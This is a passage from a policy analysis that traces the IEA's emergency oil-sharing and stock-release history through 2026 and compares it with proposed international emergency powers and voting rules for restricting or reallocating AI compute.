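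The Secretariat traced the shortage to a severe winter, technical problems, a drop in Soviet deliveries and Sweden's price controls. The price controls may have hurt Sweden's case. Companies have little reason to send oil to a country with capped prices if they can sell it for more elsewhere, and other governments could fairly ask why they should make up the shortfall. Scott does not record whether anyone made this argument.

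In June Lantzke found several large oil companies willing to consider helping if the Swedish government asked. The causes of the shortage soon eased, and the Board never had to consider activation again.

The Secretariat had apparently made no finding, so Sweden needed an ordinary majority to start the measures. With a finding, Sweden would have needed only two allies to keep them in force under the rule at the time. Much of what had gone wrong in Sweden would not have counted toward a finding under the letter Lantzke sent a year later.

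### War between Iraq and Iran

In autumn 1980, war between Iraq and Iran removed another 4 million barrels a day from the market. This time members had plenty of oil in storage and were using less than in recent years. In October the Board asked governments to discourage unusual purchases on the spot market, where traders sell single cargoes. It also wanted oil companies to draw on their stocks until supply matched demand.

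Spot prices still rose to about $40 by December. Ministers then extended the October measures into 1981 and in effect let members' reserves fall below the required 90 days. They also asked the Executive Director to find oil for countries that were badly short. One stated purpose was to prevent situations that would justify the single-member measures, which Scott calls "relatively heavy and costly". Turkey was short of oil and money, and a pipeline had closed. The IEA looked for help, but Turkey's supply recovered in January 1981 before the agency had arranged any.

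Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave, whose 1982 study Scott quotes, gave the agency limited credit for ending the crisis. Refiners had full tanks and faced a weak market and high interest rates, so they would probably have sold from stock without being asked. But Badger and Belgrave thought governments had helped a great deal by not bidding against one another and by signalling that companies could use the compulsory reserves.

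### Rehearsing the system

Officials kept preparing for oil sharing even though governments avoided using it. The agency tested the system in 1976, 1978, 1980, 1983, 1985, 1988 and 1992. Each test began with an imaginary disruption large enough to pass a treaty threshold. Companies, governments and the Secretariat then went through the allocation procedure. Some tests took less than a month and others more than two months. Nobody signed contracts, moved oil or gave companies compulsory orders.

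The early tests covered basic systems such as data and communications. The 1980 test assessed the national bodies that would organise sharing, and later ones trained new staff and tried out changes to the procedures. The 1992 test used real company data from the Gulf crisis. It produced a long list of recommendations, and the agency completely revised its operating manuals afterwards.

Scott concludes from these results that the agency was highly prepared. The tests suggest that trained staff could run the system, at least on paper. They could not show whether governments would agree to use it, because every scenario assumed a shortage that had already passed the threshold.

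In 1977 oil companies proposed an arbitration centre because they feared disputes over prices, cancelled contracts and diverted ships. Governments would not let it hear claims against them, and the centre that the Board set up in July 1980 covers only disputes between buyers and sellers of oil that arise from oil sharing. As of 1994, it had never been used.

### From oil sharing to stock releases

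The experience of 1979–81 persuaded members that they needed a response to smaller shortages. In December 1981 the Board adopted a decision that requires it to meet promptly when a disruption threatens serious economic damage. The decision lists measures the Board may consider, including using stocks, restricting consumption and switching to other fuels. It also created a monthly survey of oil supplies, but the data were so poor that the agency dropped it in 1993.

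In July 1984 the Board went further with a procedure for coordinated stock releases, called Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures. The Secretariat had argued that a release puts oil on the market at once and calms buyers who fear a shortage. Governments have also already paid for the oil, so using it adds nothing to the cost of the crisis. By 1984 they controlled much larger stocks than in 1974.

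When the Board's chairman decides that the world has lost, or is about to lose, a significant amount of oil, the Board must meet. Countries that want to release stocks then consult on the total volume and how much each will provide. They try to reach a consensus on what each plans to do "by national decision", and the Board takes the result into account when it decides its overall response. Every member promised to help restore the balance between supply and demand, but the 1984 decision sets no amounts.

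A stock release, unlike oil sharing after a finding, happens only if governments agree to it. Scott acknowledges the loss of what he calls the "fail-safe", but points out that the treaty system is still available for the worst shortages. The Board's 1995 policy extended the procedure to disruptions of any size.

### The Gulf War plan

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 and the United Nations embargo that followed removed 4.3 million barrels a day from the market. About two-thirds of that loss directly affected IEA countries. Spot prices doubled within two months. The Board met a week after the invasion and decided not to act, because Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and other producers could supply more oil and members' stocks were high. It met several more times that autumn and asked each government to be ready to release stocks or cut demand at short notice.

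On 11 January 1991, days before the deadline for Iraq to withdraw, the Board adopted a plan to make 2.5 million barrels a day available. Stocks would provide four-fifths of this, and most of the rest would come from lower demand. The Board left it to Executive Director Helga Steeg to start the plan after consulting governments. She gave notice to start it on 17 January, the day the air campaign began, after a long round of telephone calls.

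This time each country had its own target. The United States promised 45 per cent of the total, Japan 14 per cent, Germany 7 per cent, and Italy and France 5 per cent each. The United States, Japan and the United Kingdom relied entirely on stocks, while Spain and Sweden planned only to cut demand. France, Finland and Iceland took part without being members, so they had no votes and the treaty could not bind them.

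Buyers took only about half the oil that the United States and Germany offered. Peter Huggins, a senior IEA official, argued that the offer itself had mattered most, because it reassured traders that there was enough oil. The agency's Standing Group on Emergency Questions also credited the plan with calming the market, but thought the early success of the military campaign had been decisive. The Board ended the plan on 6 March 1991, within a week of the end of the fighting.

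### Six releases

| Agreed | Cause | Volume | How members decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | 2.5 million barrels a day, mostly from stocks | The Board adopted a plan and the Executive Director started it |
| September 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | About 60 million barrels | Agreement among members |
| June 2011 | Civil war in Libya | About 60 million barrels | Agreement among members |
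| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels | Agreement at a ministerial meeting |
| April 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | About 120 million barrels | Agreement at a ministerial meeting |
| March 2026 | Closure of the Strait of Hormuz | 400 million barrels announced, 426 million pledged | Unanimous decision |

The agency also drew up response plans for the year-2000 computer problem, and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and in 2002, according to Bamberger's *Supplement to Volumes I, II & III* (2004). None of these plans led to a release of oil stocks.

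In 2022 IEA members released emergency oil stocks to prevent a shortage after Russia invaded Ukraine. Rigzone's *IEA Confirms 60MM Barrel Release* reports that they wanted to send a "unified and strong" message that the invasion would not leave the market short. They agreed to release 60 million barrels, half of them from the United States, and then pledged slightly more. Hellenic Shipping News' *IEA Member Countries agree to new emergency oil stock release* (2022) reports that ministers approved a further release a month later, before they had published its size. The two releases totaled about 183 million barrels, according to Bloomberg Government's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026).

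### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026 and soon stopped almost all shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Nearly 20 million barrels of oil a day normally pass through it, about a fifth of the world's supply. The price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, reached almost $120 a barrel in early March and then fell back below $90, according to Ada Derana's *IEA agrees to release 400 million barrels of oil* (2026).

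Executive Director Fatih Birol convened an extraordinary meeting of member governments on 10 March, according to Journal of Petroleum Technology's *IEA Vows Oil Release To Ease Pressure From Middle East Conflict*. The next day he announced the release of 400 million barrels, more than twice as much as in 2022. Business Standard's *IEA to release record 400 million barrels of oil from stockpiles* (2026) reports that he called the decision unanimous. Earlier that day, without waiting for the decision, Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had said that her country would start releasing oil as early as 16 March because it depended so heavily on the Middle East.

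The IEA (2026) announced that each member country would release its oil over a period that suited its national circumstances. In an update, the IEA (2026) said governments had submitted plans under which members in Asia and Oceania would start immediately and those in Europe and the Americas would start at the end of March.

Energy analysts warned before the announcement that even the fastest possible release could not replace the oil that normally passes through the strait. The 400 million barrels equal about twenty days of that traffic. Members had released about 330 million by mid-October, or roughly 1.5 million barrels a day over seven months.

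### Who supplied the oil in 2026

By 20 March members had pledged 426 million barrels. According to the IEA's list, 280 million would come from public stocks, 119 million from stocks that companies must hold by law, and 28 million from extra production in Canada and Mexico. The figures were provisional, and several governments had not yet given details.

The agency normally divides a release according to recent oil consumption. The table compares the largest pledges, and Mexico's, with two divisions of 400 million barrels, one based on approximate consumption in the mid-2020s and the other on the oil consumption votes, which date from 1973. All figures are in millions of barrels.

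| State | Pledge | By present consumption | By oil consumption votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | 178 | 168 |
| Japan | 79.8 | 28 | 56 |
| Canada | 23.6 | 21 | 16 |
| South Korea | 22.5 | 22 | 4 |
| Germany | 19.5 | 19 | 28 |
| France | 14.6 | 13 | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 14.0 | 12 | 20 |
| Türkiye | 11.7 | 10 | 4 |
| Spain | 11.6 | 11 | 8 |
| Italy | 10.0 | 12 | 20 |
| Mexico | 3.9 | 17 | 8 |

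Most of the larger pledges are close to what present consumption would suggest. This is clearest for South Korea, Germany, France and Italy, whose votes are far out of line with the oil they now use. The 1991 Gulf War plan can't show whether shares followed votes or consumption, because the two were still similar. The American, Japanese and German shares matched their oil consumption votes to within about one percentage point, but the 1973 weights behind those votes were then still a fair guide to consumption.

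Japan was the main exception in 2026, pledging almost three times its share. It had very large stocks and an urgent need for oil. Mexico, which produces much of its own oil and has no reserve obligation, offered only extra production.

Among the smaller contributors, Poland pledged 7.5 million barrels, Hungary 6.1 million, the Netherlands 5.4 million and Australia 4.8 million. Austria pledged 2.4 million, the Czech Republic 2.2 million, Sweden 2.1 million, and Greece and Portugal 2 million each. Finland pledged 1.8 million, Ireland 1.7 million, New Zealand 1.6 million and Denmark 1.2 million. The smallest pledges came from Lithuania (0.6 million), Norway (0.4 million), Belgium, Estonia and Latvia (0.3 million each) and Luxembourg (0.1 million). Slovakia and Switzerland were not on the list.

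Some of these amounts differ considerably from the countries' shares of consumption. Hungary, which has no oil consumption votes, pledged about four times its share. Belgium pledged far less than its share of about 5 million barrels, though its details were still incomplete.

### Whether the treaty threshold was met

The IEA called the war's effect the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market, but the Secretariat apparently made no finding. Neither the IEA's list of contributions nor press reports of the decisions in March and October mention a finding, the 7 per cent threshold or oil sharing.

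The loss was probably large enough to meet the IEA's emergency threshold, since the Secretariat can assume that members lose oil in the same proportion as the rest of the world. If 40 per cent of the oil that normally passes through the strait had not reached buyers by other routes, world supply would have fallen by 8 per cent. Pipelines and producers elsewhere could replace some of the oil, so the net loss was smaller than the drop in traffic, but the strait was almost closed.

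Japan alone could have met the single-member threshold. It buys most of its crude oil from the Gulf, and it uses about 3.2 million barrels a day, so a loss of about 225,000 barrels a day would have been enough. There is no report that Japan asked for a finding.

The agency's own rules may explain part of this. Lantzke's 1980 letter excludes shortages that would soon end, and in March many governments may have expected the strait to reopen. The 1995 policy also requires the Secretariat to take planned stock releases into account. Spread over four months, 400 million barrels would be 3.3 million barrels a day, about 7 per cent of members' consumption. The actual pace was less than half that, so by the autumn the stock releases were a much weaker reason for avoiding a finding.

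Governments also had political reasons to prefer a stock release. Oil sharing would have required every member, including the United States, which produces more oil than it uses, to cut consumption by at least 7 per cent. A release let each government decide when to sell its oil and spared drivers any compulsory cut. No government appears to have given these reasons in public.

### The dispute over diesel

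By autumn, the most serious shortage was of diesel. The wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries and disrupted tanker traffic, and diesel prices had reached record highs in many countries. President Donald Trump, who wanted lower prices before the congressional elections on 3 November, pressed European governments to release more from their reserves. He threatened to ban exports of American diesel if they refused, according to The Business Times' *IEA to speed up release of oil stocks* (2026).

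The treaty was meant to stop members from competing for oil in this way, but its thresholds apply to the total supply of oil products, so a country could be badly short of diesel without having lost 7 per cent of its oil.

On 2 October, before the IEA's Board met, the G7 members agreed to release 100 million barrels over four months, with a large amount of diesel in the first twenty days, and not to ban diesel exports to one another. The Straits Times' *325 million barrels of oil from strategic reserves released* notes that the G7 did not say whether this was new oil or included what remained of the March pledge. On 3 October the IEA announced that its members had released 325 million barrels.

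JPMorgan analysts thought the G7 had mostly promised to deliver the old pledges faster, according to Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026). Subtracting 325 million barrels from the 426 million pledged leaves about 100 million, which supports their view. Germany's economy ministry also described its contribution as part of the volume agreed in March.

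On 7 October IEA members supported a faster release with priority for diesel, and the Governing Board confirmed this on 15 October. According to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026), members had by then released about 330 million barrels. The Board agreed to release the remaining 100 million or so promptly, "in line with national circumstances", and more than 20 million barrels of diesel as soon as possible. Some countries had already exceeded their pledges or planned to do so.

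The Board also called on members that could produce or refine more oil to do so, according to UA.News' *IEA members to accelerate release of 100 million barrels of oil*. It asked the Secretariat to keep the Board and G7 leaders informed about whether more action was needed.

The American government told other members that these plans were still too modest, according to the Business Times. Some members had been slow to deliver. Spain had released only 3.7 million of the 11.5 million barrels it pledged in March, though it announced another 4.4 million for October. A member that falls behind faces no penalty, because the March decision gave each country its own timetable.

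### Did the weights matter?

The Board may usually have reached consensus because governments ignored the voting weights, or because the side that would have lost gave way, since everyone knew how a vote would end. Neither would leave a vote in the record, so the evidence has to come from what members agreed to do.

Under the treaty, voting weights matter very little for stock releases. A weighted majority can only recommend a release, and a binding decision to release a certain amount would probably need unanimity because it would impose a new obligation. The 1984 procedure relies on national decisions instead. If a government had refused to take part in March 2026, the others could have gone ahead without it but could not have forced it to sell oil.

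The 2026 pledges also suggest that voting weights did not shape countries' contributions. If they had, South Korea might have offered much less, and Germany and Italy more. Contributions followed recent consumption even where countries' votes did not. But the pledges are evidence only of how members shared the burden, not of whether the countries with the most votes had more say over the total or the timing.

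American influence does not seem to have declined with its votes either. The United States has a much smaller share of the combined votes than in 1974, yet it still put heavy pressure on the other members in October 2026. It owned the largest reserve, provided 40 per cent of the release and could threaten to stop exporting diesel. The G7 states together have too few votes for even an ordinary majority in the Board, but they reached their agreement two weeks before the Board adopted its statement.

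There is better evidence that the voting rules mattered for the treaty's own measures. In 1980 ministers chose informal help for countries in trouble partly so that no country would need the single-member measures. The 1995 policy of trying lighter measures first would also have been pointless if governments had thought the Secretariat would never make a finding. Once it does, any eight states can stop the others from blocking group-wide measures, which gives governments that dislike oil sharing a good reason to agree on a stock release early. But this pressure comes mainly from the number of states, because oil consumption votes play only a small part in the special majority.

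The Swedish case is the only known one in which the majority rule may have decided whether members shared oil. The United States could have blocked Sweden's request with Japan's support, but there is no record that either country opposed it. Sweden may have had too little support on the Board, in which case the result would have been the same with equal votes.

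## Proposed emergency powers over AI compute

In an emergency, an international AI agency could restrict or reallocate compute. Restrictions could include halting the training of an AI system, lowering the amount of compute that developers may use or shutting down a data centre. To reallocate compute, the agency could reserve capacity for defence or research, or have members lend compute to a country whose supply had failed.

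Only powers to reallocate compute resemble the IEA's oil sharing. IEA members must also cut their consumption in an emergency, but they do so to leave oil for countries that have lost supplies. An agency would halt a training run because the run seemed dangerous, and nobody else would need the idle chips. Most published proposals are about restricting compute, and few discuss how countries might share it in a crisis.

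### What each power involves

Training an AI system can keep thousands of chips busy for months. Regulators measure the size of a training run by the number of calculations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments use this measure because they often learn what a system can do only after its training, or even after its release.

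A limit on training compute weakens over time because better methods let developers achieve more with the same amount. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, if an agency banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a run of about 10²³ FLOP two years later would produce a system as capable as one trained at the limit when the ban began. After a little over four years, 10²² FLOP would be enough.

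Progress can also come in jumps. The network design behind today's language models cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. An agency that learned of such an advance would have to lower its limit quickly or accept that the limit no longer worked.

Shutting down a whole cluster of connected chips would be a blunter measure. Data centres also run finished AI systems for customers, so closing one could interrupt services unrelated to the danger.

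In a reallocation, a country can lend compute without shipping chips, because foreign users can run programs in its data centres over the internet. But nobody can store unused computing time, and Belfield points out that advanced chips become outdated within years or even months. A stockpile of chips would therefore lose its value much faster than a stockpile of oil.

An agency could instead keep a working data centre idle, but this would be expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. Keeping one idle for a year would mean giving up more than $2 billion in revenue. Paying operators for the right to take over part of their capacity in an emergency would probably be cheaper, but their customers would lose that capacity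 just when they might need it.

### Emergency limits for thirty days

A draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) contains one of the most detailed emergency procedures. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that AI far more intelligent than people would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. The treaty would restrict AI training and research and set up an International Superintelligence Agency to apply the restrictions.

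Under Article III, every country in the treaty would have one vote in the agency's Conference, which would set general policy and adopt the budget. A 15-member Executive Council would oversee the agency's staff. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) would each have a seat, and the Conference would elect the other ten from different parts of the world for two-year terms. The Council would appoint a Director-General to lead the staff.

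An emergency change would then go through these steps:

1. The Director-General changes a limit immediately because waiting would pose a security risk. The change can apply to the permitted size of training runs, the size of chip cluster that the treaty covers or the boundaries of restricted research.
2. The change stays in force for 30 days. It can continue after that only if the Council approves.
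3. The Council tries to reach a consensus, with the Director-General's help.
4. If the Council has not agreed after 24 hours, it votes. A majority of the members present and voting can keep the change, and otherwise it ends.

If a new training method led the Director-General to cut the permitted size of training runs by a factor of ten, developers would have to comply before any government had voted. If all 15 Council members later voted, eight could keep the lower limit. The Council's quorum is ten, so six votes would be enough if only ten members attended, or fewer if some abstained.

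No Council member would have a veto, so the ten elected members could keep the lower limit in force even if all five permanent members objected. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. The United States would have one vote out of 15, the same as an elected member with no large data centres.

The Director-General would have more discretion than the IEA's Secretariat, which compares a shortage with a fixed percentage. Article III requires only that inaction "poses a security risk" and does not define the risk or ask for any particular evidence. This discretion is partly offset because the new limit would lapse after 30 days if the Council were divided, whereas a divided IEA Board leaves emergency measures in place.

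Article III also does not specify when the 24 hours begin, so a change could lapse before the vote if the Council started its discussions on the last day. An ordinary majority could presumably cancel a change early, since that is the default voting rule. But Article III does not stop the Director-General from making the same change again after the Council has rejected it. The Council would need a two-thirds majority to recall a Director-General who did this.

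### A council of two

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, propose a very different Council. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could later admit other states with significant power over AI development. A technical body would make quick decisions, but any Council member could veto them, so either country could block a new limit.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for such a small Council. Most leading AI development takes place in the United States and China, so an agreement has to suit both, and the agreement can change more quickly if fewer parties have to approve. Other countries would have no vote on the rules they had to follow. The paper's authors expect most of them to join anyway, because of the two powers' influence and benefits such as access to AI infrastructure. If these were not enough, the coalition could use economic sanctions.

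Strict limits would apply even without an emergency. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than developers used for some models released in 2025, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in those facilities, so they would already know where most of the chips were in an emergency.

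Both MIRI drafts would restrict compute without redistributing it. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their plan and suggest starting with transparency measures.

### Withholding chips and licences

Belfield uses the international control of nuclear material as a model. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, check that countries followed them and promote access to AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that did not meet the standards. A country could regain access to the chips by complying.

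Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies and exclude China. The chip agreement would need the active participation of only a few countries, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in chip production. Belfield admits the arrangement could seem unfair to countries outside this group, especially large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

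Cutting off a country's access to new chips would be a slow way to stop a dangerous project, because the country could keep using the chips it had and would fall behind only as newer ones came out. Belfield's account of the agency includes no emergency trigger and no voting rule, even for deciding that a country has failed to meet the standards.

A faster method would build the control into the chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Ramiah and colleagues propose licences that let a chip perform a set number of calculations before it needs a new licence. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second would use up a licence for 10²¹ in about twelve days of constant running. An authority could pause AI development by refusing new licences, and this would work even for chips with no internet connection.

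Ramiah and colleagues suggest a national regulator or a treaty body as the licensing authority. Chips would stop whenever the authority failed to renew their licences, so if a treaty body needed unanimity to renew, one government could halt everyone's training by withholding its vote. If the body instead needed unanimity to refuse a renewal, one government could keep its own chips running.

### Who would decide

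*International AI Institutions*, a review by the Institute for Law & AI, covers 49 earlier proposals and finds relatively few on emergency response. Two proposals it describes under other headings would also give experts or officials a part in starting emergency measures. One is a treaty on emerging technologies, proposed by Wilson in 2013, under which a body of experts would decide whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern" about a line of research. If it found them, governments would have to regulate the research or ban it temporarily. This is closer to the IEA's procedure than most later proposals are, because the experts' finding would oblige governments to act.

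Gutierrez proposed a forum of governments that would decide by supermajority, and a permanent secretariat that could issue international alerts about dangerous AI systems. AI developers could challenge an alert before an arbitration board.

| Proposal | Members | What leads to action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | All treaty parties, with a Council of 15 | The Director-General sees a security risk | The Director-General for 30 days, then a majority of Council members present and voting |
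| Scher and colleagues | Led by the United States and China, open to others | Limits always apply, and a technical body makes quick decisions | Any Council member can veto |
| Belfield | Probably American allies without China | A country fails to meet the standards | No voting rule |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | A national regulator or a treaty body | Risk, legal status or failure to follow safety rules | The licensing authority, whose form is open |
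| Wilson, as described by LawAI | Treaty parties | Reasonable grounds for concern | A body of experts |
| Gutierrez, as described by LawAI | Member states | Large-scale harm from AI | A supermajority of governments, with alerts from the secretariat |

The decision rules in the first two rows reflect a disagreement about power. A one-country, one-vote Council could order the United States or China to stop a project it considered vital, and that country might then ignore the order or leave the treaty. A two-country Council avoids this problem but would be useless if both governments wanted to continue.

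### Rationing and sharing

An opinion essay on illuminem, a platform for writing about sustainability, makes the closest published comparison with the oil crisis of 1973. It predicts that governments will ration compute as they once rationed fuel, with defence taking priority over uses such as TikTok. It recalls the American response to the embargo, including the Strategic Petroleum Reserve and lower speed limits, and argues that a compute crisis would require similar measures. It also warns that countries with a lot of compute could form a "digital OPEC". The essay does not mention the IEA or explain how countries would share compute.

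Other proposals would spread access to compute in normal times. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) suggests auctioning permits for compute, as some governments do for carbon emissions, and spending part of the revenue on auditing and safety work in countries that lack it. The article acknowledges limits to the comparison, since compute is not harmful in itself. According to Belfield, a French government commission recommended a "1% AI" fund to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries.

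Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to form a coalition, partly because no single country can build all the infrastructure it needs. They suggest faster approval for allied investment, joint industrial policy, shared safety research and common rules for reporting incidents. These measures would increase the members' total capacity but would not commit them to lending any of it in an emergency.

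LawAI mentions a precedent from nuclear energy, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) fuel bank, which holds uranium for eligible countries whose normal supply of reactor fuel has failed. An AI agency could in principle hold computing capacity on similar terms, though chips, unlike uranium, lose value in storage.

No published proposal appears to use the IEA as a model for an AI agency or to apply its oil-sharing formula to chips. The IEA is not among the 59 institutions that LawAI's review lists as possible examples. The review discusses consensus and simple majority as voting rules for a new AI institution, but not weighted votes.

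None of the proposals in the table would allot votes by compute either. Forethought, which had a joint AI project in mind, comes nearest by describing two technical organisations that weighted votes by something other than money lent or goods traded. One of them, Intelsat, ran communications satellites and based votes on each member's use of the system. At first, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over at least some European members. If a decision was still pending after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could meet without European support.

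The other organisation is ITER, an international project to develop nuclear fusion, in which votes follow members' contributions. The European Union has about 45 per cent of the votes and each other member about 10 per cent, but many decisions need unanimity. ITER's members include the United States, China, Russia and India, so rival powers have accepted weighted votes in a technical project. However, ITER manages a shared facility and cannot order its members to shut down their own facilities.

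### What governments have agreed

By October 2026, no agreement between governments had given an international body the power to restrict or reallocate compute. Their agreements mainly covered exchanging information and testing AI systems. In 2024, for example, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, which evaluate advanced models.

In July 2026 Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, wrote that no multilateral body had technical staff who could examine an AI company's work. The UN had adopted a Global Digital Compact, and its new scientific panel on AI had just published a first assessment, but the UN's work dealt with the effects of AI, not the companies that make it. The British and American governments were testing advanced models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Accascina wants the UN to have a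 similar role, so he has a reason to stress the gap.

Some governments have more power at home. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It also had compute-based reporting rules from 2023 until January 2025, when President Trump revoked them.

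The United States also showed in 2026 that one government can act alone in a crisis. According to Accascina, an export-control order took the American AI developer Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later the Department of Commerce allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it. The White House decided first to restrict access and then to ration it, though it was controlling a finished model and not chips. Foreign users had no vote, and European officials complained publicly about their dependence on Washington.

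### Counting chips and enforcing limits

An agency would need to know where compute was before it could restrict or share it. In 2023 the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* found that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity. Researchers have since produced estimates, but companies do not have to disclose all their data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, for example, can compare only the publicly known large sites in Europe.

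Advanced chips are easier to trace than most goods because so few companies make and buy them. Belfield thinks a useful register could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially if their owners want to hide them. Scher and colleagues would use supply records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

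*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 technical methods for monitoring compute and enforcing limits. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long. Large training runs use a lot of electricity for long periods, so power data can help locate them. These methods work now, but existing compute rules still depend on figures that companies report themselves.

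Software can already identify AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests. But most of its warnings could be false if few computing jobs are AI training. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs were AI training and the software classified 95 per cent of each kind correctly, it would detect 19 training runs but wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Researchers have not systematically tested the software against developers who deliberately disguise their training.

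Having the chips themselves count calculations would be more reliable. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they were not designed to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. The licences proposed by Ramiah and colleagues depend on this kind of technology. Ansari concludes that the methods most useful for an international treaty are also the least developed.

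Better meters would still leave enforcement to governments. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that the IAEA can inspect nuclear sites and report violations but cannot itself punish a country. The same is largely true of the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the ban, but Russia, which has a veto in the UN Security Council, blocked tougher measures. An AI agency could face the same problem if a powerful country protected the owner of a forbidden cluster.

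A cooperating government can stop a training run without special chips by ordering the data centre to shut it down. The technical difficulty is proving to other countries that the run has stopped. Reallocation is easier to verify, since a country that borrows compute will notice if the capacity fails to arrive. Cloud companies already rent out chips remotely and bill customers for the time they use. An emergency lending scheme could therefore start with existing technology, although the members would still have to agree on who gives up capacity and who pays for it.

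## The IEA's voting formula applied to compute

Suppose 30 countries founded an AI agency with emergency powers over compute and copied the IEA's voting rules. Each member would have three general votes, and the members would divide another 100 compute votes according to their shares of AI compute. A majority would require 114 of the 190 combined votes and half of the general votes cast. This example shows how the rules would work when one country's share of compute is much larger than any country's share of oil.

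### What to count

Governments report their countries' oil consumption every month, and the figure doesn't depend on who owns the refineries. Compute has no equivalent statistic. A country's share of compute could mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own or the computing its residents use.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The ownership figures come from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, according to its *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). Many of these companies' data centres are abroad. If votes followed ownership, a Microsoft data centre in Dublin would add to the American total, although it is the Irish government that could inspect it or order it to shut down.

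Compute use is the closest match to oil consumption. The IEA's founders didn't count fuel for international shipping as consumption, because a port that refuels foreign ships doesn't consume the oil. By the same reasoning, chips rented to foreign customers should count toward the customers' countries. But use is very hard to measure. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind used the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025.

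Estimates for whole countries are no better. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on how much computing its AI services need and the assumption that a fifth of its chips are working at any moment. The same method would give 5.6 million if a tenth were working and 1.9 million if three-tenths were.

Location is easier to establish because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging and appear in customs records. On this basis, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not determine who owns it or who can use it. However, the government where the machine is located can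 have it switched off, so the example below uses location as the best measure for an agency that would order shutdowns.

The founders would also have to choose a unit:

- **Number of chips.** 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies on weaker models.
- **Number of data centres.** The United States has 5,427, or 45 per cent of the world total, according to The Asset. Most of them were not built for AI.
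- **Electricity.** The IEA itself estimates how much power data centres use. The growth figures that the Hindi-language news site ABP Live takes from the agency imply that the United States used about 45 per cent of the world total in 2024 and China about 25 per cent. This comes closest to an official statistic, but it would give extra votes to countries with inefficient chips.

Even computing power has rival definitions. H100-equivalents usually compare chips by their peak number of simple calculations per second, but Zakaria warns in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that memory and software also affect what a chip can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while ordinary compute grew 2.6 times. Countries with different kinds of chips would have reason to argue for different units.

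Oil-weighted votes never gave governments much reason to hide their consumption, but some chips would go uncounted. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of the country's compute. China would gain votes by declaring these chips, but it would also be admitting that they were smuggled and making them subject to the agency's orders.

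### Who could block a vote

Opponents need 77 combined votes to block a majority. Each state has three general votes, so a state with at least 74 compute votes can block a majority alone. The United States has only 42 oil consumption votes in the IEA.

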